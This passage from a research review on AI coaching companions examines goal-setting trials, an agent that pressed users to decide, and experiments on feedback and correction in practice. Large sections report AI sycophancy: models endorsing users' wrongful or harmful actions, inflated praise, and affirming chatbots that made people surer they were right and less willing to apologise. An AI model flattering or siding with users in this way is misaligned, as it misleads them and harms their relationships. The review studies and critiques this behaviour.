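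A similar trial supports only half of this account. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach called Leon, with a written questionnaire on closely matched topics, or without support. They analysed the 323 who returned two weeks later and passed the attention checks. Leon's users felt more accountable for their goals than questionnaire users did (d = 0.43), so they did treat it as someone to answer to. But they were no less committed to their goals, which reflected their own interests and values to the same degree. They had made more progress than people without support (d = 0.33), but not reliably more than questionnaire users (d = 0.08).

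Many people gave up on the questionnaire, which had a 20-minute minimum. Those who finished were probably more determined than average, which should have made Leon's users look less committed by comparison, but it did not. This counts against the idea that answering to an AI generally weakens commitment, though Schimpf and colleagues measured commitment with a single question per goal and did not measure ownership directly. Leon's users also had one conversation, compared with four in Soh's trial.

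People can feel much less ownership of their goals when an AI writes them, even without any conversation. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 adults to write a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own. The others received three goals that a language model had drafted from their reflection, and had to retype them word for word. Judges rated the AI's goals as more specific and measurable, but the people who received them felt much less ownership (4.19 out of 7, against 6.22 among those who wrote their own, d = 1.38) and less commitment (d = 1.19). Two weeks later, 46.6 percent of the people with AI-written goals said they had acted on at least two of them, compared with 72.8 percent of those who had written their own.

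The career agent didn't take over the work in this way. Participants reached their own conclusions, and the audit found only two turns in which the agent gave long, unprompted advice. In the larger study, it asked people to summarize the main themes for themselves. If they lost ownership of their plans, it was not because the agent wrote them. The finding matters more for a companion that gives Dana a finished sentence to send to Jonas.

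Some evidence points in the opposite direction. In *AI-Guided Value Clarification and Wise Reasoning*, a study of 111 Chinese students, Wen and Ma (2026) report that AI-guided reflection improved the students' sense of agency and authenticity, while written prompts improved the quality of their reasoning. The study is a conference poster, so it is only weak evidence against a general rule that talking to an AI makes people feel less in charge.

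The two explanations may also work together. A question like "Which one would you try first?" is harder to ignore when an agent that talks like a person is waiting for an answer than when it appears on a form. To separate the explanations, a study would need to include both a form that repeats its questions and an agent that does not.

### Instructions about manner

In the larger study, the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions a designer gives a model) also included an instruction to ask "gently challenging" questions. The agent challenged participants in 1.2 percent of its turns, and 55 percent of participants never received a challenge in four days. The prompt in the student study had no such instruction, and that agent challenged people in 1.1 percent of its turns.

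The exact figures are uncertain because the human coders agreed least on what counted as a challenge. Both the participants and the prompt also changed between the studies. But none of this suggests that challenges were common. The trial therefore tested an agent that asked people questions, restated what they said, praised them and pressed them to decide. It provides little evidence about the effect of an agent that raises doubts.

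Nepal and colleagues distinguish between instructions that anyone can check by counting and instructions about manner. They report that the agent followed only instructions of the first kind, and not all of those.

| Instruction | Study | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Larger | 72% of replies complied |
| Finish with the scripted ending | Larger | 98% of sessions did |
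| Ask only one question at a time | Student | 39% of turns asked for several answers |
| Get at least 15 responses per session | Student | 7% of sessions reached 15 |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Larger | 1.2% of turns contained a challenge |
| Summarize occasionally | Larger | 84% of turns restated or summed up what the person had said |

The agent also kept to the length limit less often as conversations went on, in 82 percent of replies early in a session but only 62 percent after the fifteenth turn. On the planning day, when it had to collect three steps with four details each, it often asked several questions and requested a commitment all at once.

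One possible reason for the difference is that developers train and test models on instructions that a program can score, and a program can count sentences more easily than it can recognise a gentle challenge. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o did in 2025, but a designer would have to read or label the conversations to find out, since a reply that fails to challenge someone looks normal.

But an agent that follows its instructions does not always produce a good result. The script for each activity told the agent to get the person to decide on something, and it did.

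### Asking once

Nepal and colleagues propose limits on how the companion asks for decisions. It would ask for a decision once and accept "both", "I'm not sure" or "later" as an answer. It would not praise an option in the same turn that it asks the person to choose, and it would wait until a written summary at the end to combine the choices into a plan. Software could check each reply against these rules before sending it.

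The researchers doubt that better wording would be enough to make the companion challenge people. They suggest giving a second model the single job of producing one counterpoint per session, and recording whether the person received it. Participants expressed insights about themselves in 14.6 percent of their turns on the first day, when they talked about their past, but in only 2.8 percent on the planning day. A designer who wants insight throughout could bring the person's past into every session.

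*Why This and Not That?* (2026) describes an agent that asks for a different kind of choice. The agent is a modified version of Reflecti-Mate, which tracks the kinds of thought a person has neglected. The modified version describes the pattern it has noticed, asks the person what they make of it and lets them choose what to explore next, whereas the original would silently change the subject. It never reveals which direction it would have taken. In Dana's case, it might point out that she has talked a lot about the cost of moving and hardly at all about her feelings, and ask what she thinks that means. She could then choose to keep talking about the cost.

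Nobody has yet tested whether limiting demands for a decision leaves people less doubtful, and a limit could prevent some useful commitments. In the career trial, more than half of the repeated demands ended in a commitment, and even a hesitant commitment can be better than none when a deadline is close.

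## Praise and affirmation

The career agent that pressed people to decide also praised or reassured them in about half of its turns. Nepal and colleagues found no sign that this affected anyone's career plans or mood. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, people who discussed a quarrel with an affirming chatbot were surer afterward that they were in the right than people whose chatbot disapproved. One reason for the difference is that affirmation covers several kinds of comment, any of which a companion could make after Dana refuses to wash Jonas's pans.

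| Kind of affirmation | What it affirms | What Dana might read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praise of the person | A lasting quality | "You're a born communicator." |
| Praise of the process | How she went about it | "You took a moment before you answered him." |
| Praise of the result | What she produced | "That message was clear." |
| Emotional validation | Her feelings | "Of course you're fed up." |
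| Agreement with a claim | Something she believes | "You're right, Jonas doesn't care about the flat." |
| Endorsement of an action | What she did or plans to do | "It was fair to refuse." |

Dana may deserve any of these comments, so none of them is sycophancy in itself.

A reply can affirm what a person did while contradicting what they said. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the answer "You did what's right for you." A test that measured only agreement with the user's claims would miss this affirmation.

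### Measuring excess praise

Praise that suits a beginner can be excessive for an expert. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, therefore compare the praise in a response with the praise that the situation warrants. An AI model finds each sentence that praises the user, labels its target as the person, the process or the outcome, and rates its intensity from 0 to 1. The method then calculates, for each target:

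observed praise = sum of the intensities

warranted praise = α × σ(β₀ + β₁ × (quality − expected ability))

excess praise = observed praise − warranted praise, or 0 if the result is negative

Quality is how good the user's contribution was, and expected ability is how well such a user would normally do, both scored from 0 to 1. The logistic function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so warranted praise rises with performance but levels off. The researchers fitted α and the two β values to human judgments of which responses overdid the praise. The final score is a weighted sum of the excess praise for the three targets.

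Suppose a companion replies to a message with "That was exceptionally mature", which has an intensity of 0.9. With invented values of α = 1, β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 4, the same sentence gets very different scores.

| Who wrote the message | Quality | Expected ability | Warranted praise | Excess praise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A beginner, doing well | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| An average person, doing as expected | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
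| A trained mediator, doing poorly | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested the method on responses that they had judged themselves but hadn't used to fit it. The method scored an excessive response above an acceptable one about 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for adding up the praise without considering what was warranted and 70 percent for a general-purpose AI judge. It also reached 84 percent against the judgments of two experienced schoolteachers, who had received only a definition of praise.

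By this measure, 12.0 percent of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 32.3 percent of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excess praise. For moral reasoning, the rates were 41.9 and 67.7 percent. Claude's rate was only 1.3 percent for economics questions and 0.3 percent for chemistry questions. Most of the excess praise was for the result, often by calling an ordinary remark insightful. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised the rate for Qwen3 30B from 20.4 to 37.7 percent. This is a concern for coaching companions, since people use them to get an opinion on what they have just done.

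Vennemeyer and colleagues judged quality using answer keys and scoring rubrics, so their method is harder to apply to Dana's quarrel. They also measured only the responses, so their results don't show how excess praise affects people.

### Praise and effort

Older psychology research gives some reason to expect mixed effects. In a 1996 review of 607 effects, Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback improved performance on average (d = 0.41) but worsened it in more than a third of cases. They proposed that feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. Some later studies of praise, summarized by Vennemeyer and colleagues, fit this idea. People who received process praise tended to persist longer, while person praise was associated with self-worth that depends on success. If the same holds for AI, Dana would benefit more from hearing that she paused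 before answering than that she is a born communicator.

Positive comments can also make criticism easier to accept without making people work harder. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025) had 137 people write a job cover letter and gave them harsh, AI-written criticism a few days later. Half also received a short summary that put the same criticism in positive terms. The researchers told each person that their letter had scored 2 or 4 out of 5, a score they assigned at random.

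People who received the summary felt better about the feedback (4.74 versus 3.92 out of 7) and thought it was fairer, but they did not revise their letters more, whereas people who received the low score did. The summary also repeated some of the advice, so its effect on feelings may not come from the praise alone.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied a stronger kind of affirmation, the endorsement of what someone did to another person. They began by comparing 11 AI models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often. The comparison used two sets of texts:

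- 3,027 requests for advice, for which humans endorsed the action in 39 percent of cases and the models' average rate was 48 points higher
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the community had decided that they were, of which the models endorsed 51 percent

The 49 percent therefore appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. The models also endorsed 47 percent of the actions in a third set, which described harmful, dishonest or illegal behaviour.

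The figures for the advice requests and the harmful actions cover only responses that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For the median model, that left 885 of the responses to the 3,027 requests for advice. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted the unclear responses in other ways and report that the models still endorsed actions more often than humans did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current ones may differ.

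Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of endorsement. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a single reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat:

1. Each person recalled a conflict similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business.
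2. Chance decided which of two versions of GPT-4o they talked to. One had instructions to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.
3. They exchanged eight rounds of messages, with no restrictions on what to ask or argue.
4. They rated how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves.

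| Difference with the affirming AI, on seven-point scales | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues report these differences as β, measured here in points on the rating scale, not standard deviations. Judging from the confidence interval, the live-chat effect on feeling in the right corresponds to a d of roughly 0.6. The preprint, which covers two of the experiments and 1,604 people, gives the live-chat figure for repair as 0.49. This should be −0.49, since its confidence interval runs from −0.75 to −0.22.

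A warm, chatty style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and neither did telling them that the reply came from a person. The replies also affected the messages people wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. Of those who had read the disapproving reply, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read the affirming one.

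The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from affirmation, because they compared an affirming AI with a disapproving one and people gave their ratings only after the chat. In the live chat, people's average rating for being in the right was about 5.2 with the affirming AI and 4.2 with the disapproving one. Most of that gap came from disapproval if people would have rated themselves 5.0 without any AI, but from affirmation if they would have said 4.4. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

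### Three weeks of affirmation

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral AI for comparison. The affirming AI supported users' views and reasoning, while the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. A second step removed any affirming language from the neutral AI's replies before users saw them. The five studies included 3,075 people.

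In the longest study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable personal choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where unearned approval could do harm.

| Outcome over three weeks | Affirming AI compared with neutral AI |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with real social contact | Lower, 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20) |
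| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | Smaller by 0.37 points (d = 0.19) |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference (d = −0.03) |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference (d = 0.01) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference (d = −0.08) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference (d = 0.06) |

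The fall in satisfaction was small, and satisfaction was an exploratory outcome. The researchers suggest that people were comparing the AI with their friends. People felt less understood by the AI than by other people, by 0.56 points with the neutral AI and 0.13 points with the affirming AI. In a separate study of 592 people, those who had just talked to the affirming AI expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (d = 0.18).

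This explanation is plausible, but the randomization does not directly support it. The researchers randomized which AI people talked to but not how understood people felt, and those who were already unhappy with their friends may have felt better understood by the AI. The group without AI doesn't help much either, because it did not take the surveys during the three weeks, which measured social satisfaction.

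### Praise in the career conversations

In the larger career study, Nepal and colleagues found praise or reassurance in 51.7 percent of the agent's turns. About 40 percent of these were brief openers such as "Great", so the agent gave more substantial affirmation in roughly a third of its turns, despite being instructed not to "automatically validate everything the user says". In the student study, where the agent had a milder instruction, the rate was 84 percent.

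The agent's praise varied little with what people said. It praised 48 to 57 percent of turns whether the person was exploring options, describing a bad day, revising a plan or typing a few words, and 67 percent after someone committed to a plan. One participant wrote that the study had "just reaffirmed things I already knew."

The agent praised some people in 24 percent of its turns and others in 73 percent, but people who received more praise did not do reliably better or worse on any outcome. People who began the programme in doubt about their careers received more praise, and once the researchers accounted for this, praise was no longer linked to career doubt.

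The lack of a link is only weak evidence that praise is harmless. Everyone received some praise, so the audit had no comparison group without it. The day-by-day tests could also have missed effects smaller than about 0.10. The drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found (d = 0.20) is about 0.10 on a comparable scale, so the audit could easily have missed an effect of that size.

### Why the results differ

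The studies differ in at least four ways, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

| Study | What the AI affirmed | Compared with | Assigned at random? | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | The user's actions in a real conflict | An AI that disapproved | Yes | Surer of being right, less willing to repair |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Views and reasoning on personal matters | A neutral AI | Yes | Slightly less satisfied with social contact |
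| Career audit | Mostly plans, answers and feelings | Less praise from the same agent | No | No link to any outcome |

The kind of affirmation probably matters. The companion can praise Dana's message as clear without settling whether she treated Jonas fairly, but endorsing her refusal to wash the pans gives her a reason not to apologise. The career agent mainly gave praise and reassurance. The audit could not measure whether it also endorsed bad plans, because nobody could score the merit of a stranger's career choice.

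When an AI endorses one side of a quarrel, it implicitly judges the other person, whose account it hasn't heard. Approving someone's plan to become a nurse blames nobody, and there is no relationship to repair. Affirmation may also draw attention away from the other person in a conflict, but an additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues did not find this. After one conversation about a conflict scenario, 1,099 people blamed the other person no more with the affirming AI than with the neutral one.

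That result suggests that the studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues found large differences between approval and disapproval, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found small or no differences between approval and neutrality. The result doesn't settle the question, because blaming someone else is not the same as feeling in the right. Dana could believe both that she behaved well and that Jonas had a good excuse.

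Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found further tentative evidence that disagreement can influence people. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. They gave the ordinary version no special instructions, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement. People changed their opinion in 36 to 39 percent of discussions, with no reliable difference between versions. But they became less confident in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 percent with the ordinary one. The overall difference in how often confidence fell narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests.

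People also influence how much affirmation they receive, as the doubtful participants in the career trial did. In *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, students who considered their AI more sycophantic also reported weaker self-regulation and more dependence on AI. Unlike the two randomized studies, this one is correlational, so students who already depended on AI may have used it in ways that drew more agreement.

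### What users prefer

People tend to like an affirming AI. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues' participants rated its responses 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher. They also trusted it more. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabeled, for three turns each. The affirming AI was the one that 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

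Naveed and Fain's participants liked the objective version least. They gave it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model. But in factual tests where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary model and 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic version.

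The researchers measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so these ratings don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The instructions may have changed the AI's tone as well as how often it agreed, so some people may have disliked how it disagreed. Neither sycophantic version received reliably higher approval ratings than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated opinions in 71.7 percent of cases on one test.

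Users' ratings are also a poor guide to whether a companion helps them. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Users of the objective version added an average of 14.65 words, while users of the mildly sycophantic one added 6.69, but the quality of the final emails did not detectably differ. The tasks were fairly easy, a complaint about headphones and another about noisy neighbours, so better feedback may not have been able to improve the emails much.

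People may not notice that an AI is taking their side. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the affirming and disapproving AIs as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*. Affirmation can sound impartial. For example, when a user asked about pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

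Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether three banners would reduce the influence of an affirming AI. They used the live-chat design with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to the affirming AI. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Two stronger banners warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and one of them added that this could harm relationships and well-being. Both slightly reduced trust in the AI, but people felt just as understood by it. Neither reliably made people less sure that they were in the right (d = −0.08 and −0.09) or more willing to repair the relationship.

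The labels may still have had a small effect. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to call a label ineffective only if the results ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For how strongly participants felt they were in the right, the confidence intervals for the two stronger labels include improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. Improvements that large would be about a third of the gap between the affirming and disapproving AIs in the original live chat.

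## Correction during practice

The disapproving chatbot in the quarrel experiments made people less sure that they were in the right, but the experiments didn't test whether anyone got better at handling a quarrel. A correction should help Dana get better at it, because it usually gives her something to try the next time Jonas leaves his pans in the sink.

### What a usable correction contains

*Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (2024) presents an AI model that comments on individual replies by novice counsellors, much as a supervisor would. If a reply falls short, the comment includes a goal for that point in the conversation, an explanation of what to improve and an alternative reply that fits the goal. A comment on Dana's "I'm not washing your pans again" could include the same three parts.

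| Part | What Dana might read |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | "You want Jonas to start washing his pans." |
| Fault | "You told him only what you refuse to do." |
| Reason | "He can't agree to a request you haven't made." |
| Alternative | "Try: 'Could you wash them before you go to bed?'" |

If Dana got only the alternative, she could copy it without learning anything she could use in a different quarrel, such as one about the rent. Without the reason, she would have to trust that her reply was flawed. She also needs the goal to judge whether it was, because the same reply would have been fine if she had only wanted to end the conversation.

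The comment must also identify the right fault. Lin, Sharma and colleagues (2024) built *IMBUE*, a system for practicing difficult conversations, and gave its model pairs of examples that contrasted weak replies with strong ones. Computer science students judged the system's suggestions essentially the same as an expert's 83 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4 without such examples.

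### Doing better and having learned

Dana's replies may improve only because she can see the corrections. To find out whether she has learned anything, a researcher has to test her on another quarrel without them.

Many results don't meet this standard. In *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026), the 22 novice counsellors who received AI scores and explanations improved their replies to resistant clients more than did the 21 who received none. But they could still see the feedback during the second round, so the result shows how well they did with help.

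Assisted performance can be a poor guide to learning. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI help improved people's results in a game scored in discs. In later rounds without help, they held only 0.25 more discs per game than people who had never had it, a difference that could easily be chance, yet they rated their own success more highly. People who did better with the AI tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31). Help can even leave people worse off once it is gone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) recounts that this happened to school students who practised maths with GPT-4, although *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) notes that a version giving hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

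Corrections can also produce learning that remains after they stop. In *TibetCPR* (2026), people practised chest compressions on a mannequin with or without live feedback on rhythm and depth. Those who received feedback kept their improvement in a one-minute test without it. The others improved slightly in depth during practice but lost that gain by the test.

Participants in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) also did better in their second practice conversation than in their first. However, nobody practised without feedback, so repetition or familiarity with the software could explain the improvement.

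### The CARE trial

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, compared practice with and without corrections and removed the corrections for the final test. They recruited 94 novice counsellors in the US and UK, all with less than a year's experience. Everyone used CARE, a system in which trainees counsel AI-simulated patients by text, in a single 75-minute session:

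1. They read a five-minute tutorial on basic counselling skills.
2. They spent ten minutes with a man who felt alone after the holidays.
3. They spent 20 minutes with a veteran who wanted to see his children again. Chance decided whether they could also read AI feedback on each reply they had sent.
4. They spent ten minutes, without feedback, with a young adult who had low mood and low self-esteem.

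Other AI models then classified the replies in the first and last conversations. For each person, the researchers calculated the percentage of replies that used a skill well or, for suggestions, badly.

| Percentage of replies with | Change after practice alone | Change after practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong empathy | −9.6 points (d = −0.52) | +5.4 points (d = 0.23) | d = 0.72 |
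| Strong reflections, which return to patients what they have said | +1.4 points (d = 0.18) | +3.7 points (d = 0.32) | d = 0.20 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 points (d = 0.12) | +6.6 points (d = 0.36) | d = 0.22 |
| Unsuitable suggestions | −5.9 points (d = −0.39) | −5.5 points (d = −0.28) | d = 0.02 |

Only the difference in empathy is reliable. The two groups' changes in reflections and questions did not reliably differ, although Louie and colleagues also emphasize that only the feedback group improved in these skills. That group's gains (p = .034 and .018) don't appear to remain significant after a standard correction for the 21 planned comparisons. Unsuitable suggestions became rarer by almost the same amount in both groups, so feedback can't explain that improvement.

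The empathy result is also limited because the developers trained the feedback model and the scoring models on the same collection of expert comments. The trial therefore shows that feedback moved people towards those experts' idea of empathy. No patients took part, so the trial could not test whether they found it helpful.

### Why practice alone taught the wrong lesson

Louie and colleagues think that the trainees learned from how the simulated patients reacted. The patients had instructions to resist advice, so trainees who offered a solution met with doubt and reluctance. As a result, both groups gave unsuitable advice less often. But the patients did not respond differently to empathic replies, so only the feedback showed trainees that empathy was worth the effort. Trainees who practised without feedback gradually used less empathy.

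The trainees' accounts fit this explanation. After the last conversation, 48 percent of those who had practised without feedback listed making suggestions as something they had done well, compared with 14 percent of those who had received feedback. Some had rephrased the same solution several times to persuade the patient. One explained, "I do not want to leave them with nothing". A trainee who had received feedback reported asking patients to expand on their feelings "rather than guiding them to my idea".

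The researchers also suggest that part of the drop may have a simpler cause. The last patient talked less about emotions, which prompted trainees to ask for information instead of responding to feelings. Everyone met the patients in the same order, so the 9.6-point drop does not by itself show that practice made anyone less empathic. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because the feedback group met the same reserved patient and its empathy did not fall.

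Users may learn different wrong lessons from other simulations. *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026) found that simulated clients disclosed their problems immediately and gave solution-focused responses, which left less room to practise emotional attunement. Dana would learn to raise her voice if a simulated Jonas gave in whenever she did.

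### How trainees used the corrections

Interviews and recordings from the CARE trial show that many trainees used the feedback to check whether a reply conveyed what they had intended, not just to copy the alternatives. One recalled reading the feedback and thinking, "Yes, this still does sound like an empathetic response". Another had kept returning to the same points with the patient until the feedback suggested asking him to say more. Some forgot to look at the feedback during the conversation and later regretted it.

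They also rejected corrections, for several reasons:

- The comment was wrong about the conversation. One accused a trainee of assuming feelings that the patient had stated outright.
- It contradicted another comment, for instance by discouraging an open question and then recommending one.
- The trainee had a reason for the supposed fault. One had asked vaguely about "a trip" so that the patient would bring up drugs himself.
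- The alternative was too long for a ten-minute chat.
- The trainee knew more about the problem. One with experience of addiction cases thought that the veteran's children might be at risk and would have called child protection services, and found the AI's focus on empathy "a little scary".

The feedback model was fine-tuned from Llama 2, which was released in 2023. Newer models may make fewer mistakes about what a patient has said, but that would not settle the disagreement about the veteran, which was about what mattered most.

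Trainees who have to compare their own reply with the AI's may be less likely to accept a correction automatically. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, graduate students used the practice tool CARE over five weeks and sometimes had to make this comparison, then write a new reply. They revised 15 of 17 replies, blending the two versions in ten cases and copying the AI's in five. When they received no AI feedback, they revised five of ten.

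The students rated this exercise as the most useful, yet in the next session their share of strong questions fell by about 13 percentage points relative to the comparison exercise. The researchers suggest that students were trying strategies that the scoring did not cover. Neither result is very reliable, because a software fault affected about half of the comparison sessions.

### Confidence

In the CARE trial, trainees who practised without feedback became more confident in skills such as listening and reflecting feelings (d = 0.44), even though their empathy scores fell. On average, they went from underrating themselves in these skills by 11.6 percentile points to overrating themselves by 5.7. The feedback group showed no such shift, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that feedback prevents overconfidence.

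Too many corrections can be discouraging. One trainee who received suggestions on six of seven replies said, "It feels like nothing's ever going to be right for this AI", and worried about becoming an "off the shelf counselor". Louie and colleagues propose grouping faults by type and showing one example of each, which would preserve the information but reduce the criticism.

*FaciliTrain* suggests a similar drawback, though it had only six people in each group. Average comfort with leading discussions fell by 0.67 points in the group that got AI feedback and rose by 0.33 in the group that didn't. The feedback group started out more comfortable (4.33 against 3.00), so some of the change may have happened anyway. In an earlier round of testing, people objected to compulsory extra practice after a good answer, and the developers made it optional.

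### Coaching people to express empathy

*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* reports a much larger experiment, with 968 people and 2,904 conversations. Each person had three four-minute chats with AI partners who described troubles such as losing a job or a parent. After each of the first two chats, an AI coach commented on what the person had written and answered their questions.

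An AI model rated each conversation on six behaviours, which the researchers combined into one score:

empathy score = (encouraging the partner to say more + validating emotions + demonstrating understanding) − (unsolicited advice + talking about oneself + dismissing emotions)

Compared with no help, the human coach's two videos, which lasted 92 seconds in total, raised the score by 0.55 standard deviations, the AI coach by 0.98 and the combination by 1.26. The AI coach did not comment during the chats, so these figures measure what people could do without a correction in front of them, although only minutes after receiving one. The general advice in the videos accounted for a good part of the benefit and reduced unsolicited advice about as much as the AI coach did.

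The average effect was large, but only 21.6 percent of the people with the AI coach changed by clearly more than measurement error, compared with 2.9 percent of those without help.

GPT-4o did both the coaching and the scoring, so the researchers checked its scores against human judgment. They showed 150 people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone feel more heard. When the scores differed by ten points, people chose the higher-scoring conversation 93 percent of the time. But the AI coach raised scores by only 2.9 points on average. People would prefer a conversation with that advantage about 58 percent of the time according to the researchers' own fitted curve, somewhat less than the two thirds they report.

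The experiment also suggests why people need corrections from someone else. After 87 percent of conversations, participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the AI rated only 9 percent that highly. Their self-ratings were almost unrelated to the AI's scores. An AI rater may be too strict, but strictness alone would not explain such a weak relationship.

In *IMBUE*, an earlier trial with 86 people, Lin and colleagues found a similar advantage for corrections when people practised their own difficult conversations, such as asking a boss for a raise. Skill improved by 17.6 percent with simulation and feedback but by 0.1 percent with simulation alone (d = 0.59). The improvement in skill carried over to a harder situation where people received no feedback, but gains in confidence and reductions in fear did not reliably carry over. People with feedback could also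 revise and retry their replies, so extra practice may explain some of their advantage.

### Did coached people start to sound alike?

If everyone learns from the same coach, their replies could become interchangeable. The empathy researchers tested for this by converting each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finding the most similar message by another person in the same situation:

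novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest message by someone else

Median novelty stayed between 0.402 and 0.435 in all groups and conversations. In the third conversation, it was slightly lower with the videos alone (by 0.015) or with both the videos and the AI coach (by 0.024) than with no help. It was not reliably lower with the AI coach alone. By comparison, four AI models playing the supporter averaged between 0.178 and 0.203. In the group with only the AI coach, people reused a complete phrase the coach had suggested in 1.3 percent of conversations, but 26 percent of conversations contained at least three consecutive words from one, such as "it sounds like". AI-detection software flagged no more conversations among coached people than among the others.

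These results make strong convergence after one session unlikely. They can't rule out slower convergence among people who use the same coach for months.

### What five years of chess feedback adds

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed about 52,000 people on Lichess, a free chess site, for more than five years. After a game, players can ask an AI to rate every move and show the best alternative. The AI plays far better than any human, so bad advice is hardly a concern.

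Players were more likely to request feedback on games they had won (21 percent) than on games they had lost (11 percent), although they needed it more after losses. Stronger players were more willing to examine their losses. In a simple analysis, each loss reviewed was associated with slightly better play later (0.05 points of move accuracy, against an average of 88 out of 100), and each win reviewed with slightly worse play. Neither association remained after Riedl and Bogert modelled who sought feedback and when. They conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much without the AI.

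That conclusion depends on the study's model, which tries to separate access to feedback from motivation. The model uses whether a player had ever tried the feature and how many games other people analysed that day. But players who have tried the feature may already be keener than others, so the true effect may not be exactly zero. The same bias would arise with a coaching companion if Dana requested corrections mainly for replies she was proud of. The CARE and empathy experiments avoid much of this bias because they randomly assigned access to feedback.

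The chess study also found less variety in how people opened their games. Riedl and Bogert compared 24 site updates related to the analysis feature with 18 other updates. In the 15 days after the related updates, the variety of openings across the site fell by 0.14 standard deviations, while it rose by 0.19 after the others. They acknowledge that players may have converged on better openings, but doubt this fully explains the decline.

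Better replies in conversation may also resemble one another. In the empathy experiment, the highest-scoring tenth of human conversations were less novel than average, even before any coaching. If that similarity comes from good listening, it is little cause for concern. Similarity is harder to judge when people disagree about what makes a reply better.

### When the standard is open to dispute

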